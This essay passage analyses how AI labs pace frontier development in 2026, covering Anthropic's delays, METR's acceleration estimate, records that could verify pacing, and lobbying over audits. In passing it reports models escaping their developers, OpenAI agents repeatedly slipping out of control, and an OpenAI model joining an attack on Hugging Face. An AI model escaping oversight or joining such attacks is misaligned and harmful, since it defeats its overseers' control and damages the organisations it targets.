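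Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that some launches slipped as a result. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so the pause evidently allowed some new models.

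### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Amodei's November essay gave figures for the steps Anthropic was taking alone. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he attributed the pretraining delay to a "higher standard of safety" and said that no particular incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The delay does not affect models already on sale.

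The next model may arrive less than six weeks late, because Anthropic can use the time and the chips to improve its training methods. Suppose pretraining would have taken 20 weeks, and the extra research makes it 10 percent more efficient. A run that starts six weeks late then takes 18 weeks and finishes four weeks behind schedule. Anthropic can also continue reinforcement learning on the models it already has.

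The staff transfers could matter more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. This second group is about 2 percent of the company, based on the total staff of about 5,400 implied by July's estimate of how many employees had signed the pacing statement. But far fewer people design training runs, and they are hard to replace quickly. 千龙网 reports that after escapes by its own models in the summer, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused training it considered nonessential.

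Critics paid more attention to the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in capabilities research. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. On his optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous, the waits would add up to 84 days.

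Twelve weeks is a small delay if the danger is as great as Häggström thinks, but it still has some value, particularly since safety and security staff may use each new model during the wait. A bigger weakness is that, as Parekh notes, Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

The steps went beyond what Anthropic's own policy required. In November the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. Under the version of the policy adopted in February, Anthropic must then delay only if its rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful. OpenAI was close behind and had repeatedly lost control of its agents, so Anthropic presumably could have started pretraining in November without violating the policy.

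Parekh reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day the company announced the delay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors either expected the delay to cost Anthropic little or thought it would protect the company from something worse.

### The evidence of speed

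Customers would have seen little sign of a slowdown. GPT-5.6 was still new in July, when its Sol version took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI followed it with GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its major releases came about two months apart, despite two pauses. By late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

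However, release dates lag behind development. A model released in September had probably finished most of its training before the August pause, so any effect would appear later. METR's estimate, published on November 5, is better evidence because METR used internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

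A well-specified task, such as fixing a bug, has a clear goal and a clear test of success. Progress may be slower on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers cannot judge whether "about twice" might mean 1.5 times or three times.

Even if METR's figure is only roughly right, the November delay looks small by comparison. At double speed, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If all its work stopped for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth, almost 1.8 times the old rate. METR's estimate covers October, though, so it cannot show whether the measures announced on November 30 are working.

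In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

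The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The 46 percent figure understates the progress if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit an agent. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over 230 working days. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but it is unlikely to use so much computing this way unless it thinks the agents are speeding up its work.

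In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

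Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. The News International, which describes him as the lab's chief, reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using the term more loosely than the October report, or something may have changed in six weeks. Both accounts could also be true if older ways of improving models were running out and AI's help kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

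### Slower than what?

The same difficulty affects every claim about pacing. Suppose a lab's models gained 10 points on some scale last year and would gain 30 this year at full speed, but the lab holds back and they gain 20. The lab has given up a third of its possible progress, but an outsider sees only that the rate has doubled. A second lab whose models gained the same 20 points at full speed would look no different.

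In September Amodei warned that under his plan "progress will still seem fast", so almost any speed is consistent with a lab's claim to be pacing itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic could fit either lab in the example. So could the steady rise in Google's index, if Google would otherwise have accelerated.

Four kinds of record would go a long way toward settling the question.

- **Plans from before the decision.** Schedules and budgets from August would show what a lab expected to do in November.
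- **Computing logs.** These would show how many chips worked on capabilities, and whether experiments simply replaced a postponed training run.
- **Internal dates.** The day a model finishes training, or starts helping researchers, reveals more about development than its release date does.
- **A shared scale of capability.** Without one, nobody can compare one lab's pace with another's.

A lab could cheat on the first by writing an unrealistically ambitious plan and then falling short of it. An evaluator would therefore need to receive the plan in advance and check that the lab had bought the chips and assigned the staff to carry it out. The evaluator could then publish a single comparison, for instance that a lab had planned to use 100 units of computing for capabilities research and used 70. A rival would learn a good deal about the lab's restraint from this comparison, but almost nothing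 about its methods.

In a December 4 paper on measuring capabilities, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training computing have usually been too high. So a lab could cut its training computing by 30 percent and still speed up, if its algorithms improved enough. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

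His figures suggest that some models that advanced the frontier fall below California's SB 53 threshold, which is also 10^26 operations. The state could fix this in the review of definitions due by January 2027.

Pretraining loss, which OpenAI suggested as a basis for limits, does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown the August pause, the best-known slowdown of the year. A set of difficult tasks that includes long agent projects would reflect both kinds of training, though evaluators would have to keep replacing the tasks as models mastered them.

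### Lobbying against outside audits

In September Alex Bores accused technology companies of a long habit of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's resistance to state bills on outside audits as an example. Bores had reason to resent OpenAI, since its president had helped fund a campaign to keep him out of Congress. But OpenAI did not deny lobbying against the bills in the reply Axios reported.

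OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who now leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures", admitted that the company did not yet have such a policy. He called this "the big issue" and added that OpenAI was not alone in lacking one.

A reporting policy is useful, but it does not resolve a complaint about audits. A company reports the incidents it knows about and decides how to describe them, while an auditor can find problems the company missed. OpenAI should know this, because Hugging Face discovered the July break-in before OpenAI did, and outside researchers later found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

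OpenAI does have a more consistent defense, which is that it supports federal audits rather than state ones. It has argued since 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and two weeks after Bores's post it asked for mandatory national requirements that included independent assessments. But the federal law may never pass. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing within two years, a company that defeats a state bill in the meantime leaves an 80 percent chance of no compulsory audits in that period. OpenAI could remove the suspicion by supporting state audits that end when an equally strong federal law takes effect.

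Anthropic's lobbying has matched its public position better. It supported SB 53 and helped to pass the Illinois law, though its leaked draft would have let Congress override more state laws than Amodei says he wanted. Meta's lobbying has also matched its public position, though this consistency does nothing to reduce the risk. Zuckerberg publicly opposed coordinated pacing, and his company had spent money on elections and lobbied against state rules.

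### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center criticized Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who helped organize the 2023 pause letter, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

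The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they almost certainly wanted different remedies. Presumably some wanted Anthropic to halt AI development and others wanted it to stop frightening people.

The facts behind the charge are mostly correct. Anthropic did withdraw the promise, and by METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up the company's research considerably. Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on the comparison. In July it received the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but that grade was a C+, which places it ahead of its competitors without showing that it is careful enough.

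Amodei's November essay, published 12 days later, addressed the statement's central accusation, though he may not have had the statement in mind. He denied that Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of setting an example for rivals to copy, means hurrying to finish a safe AI before someone else builds a dangerous one. He said Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

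Amodei also conceded part of the critics' case. He wrote that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. Checking this would require estimating how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, which is even harder than estimating how fast Anthropic would have moved without its own restraint.
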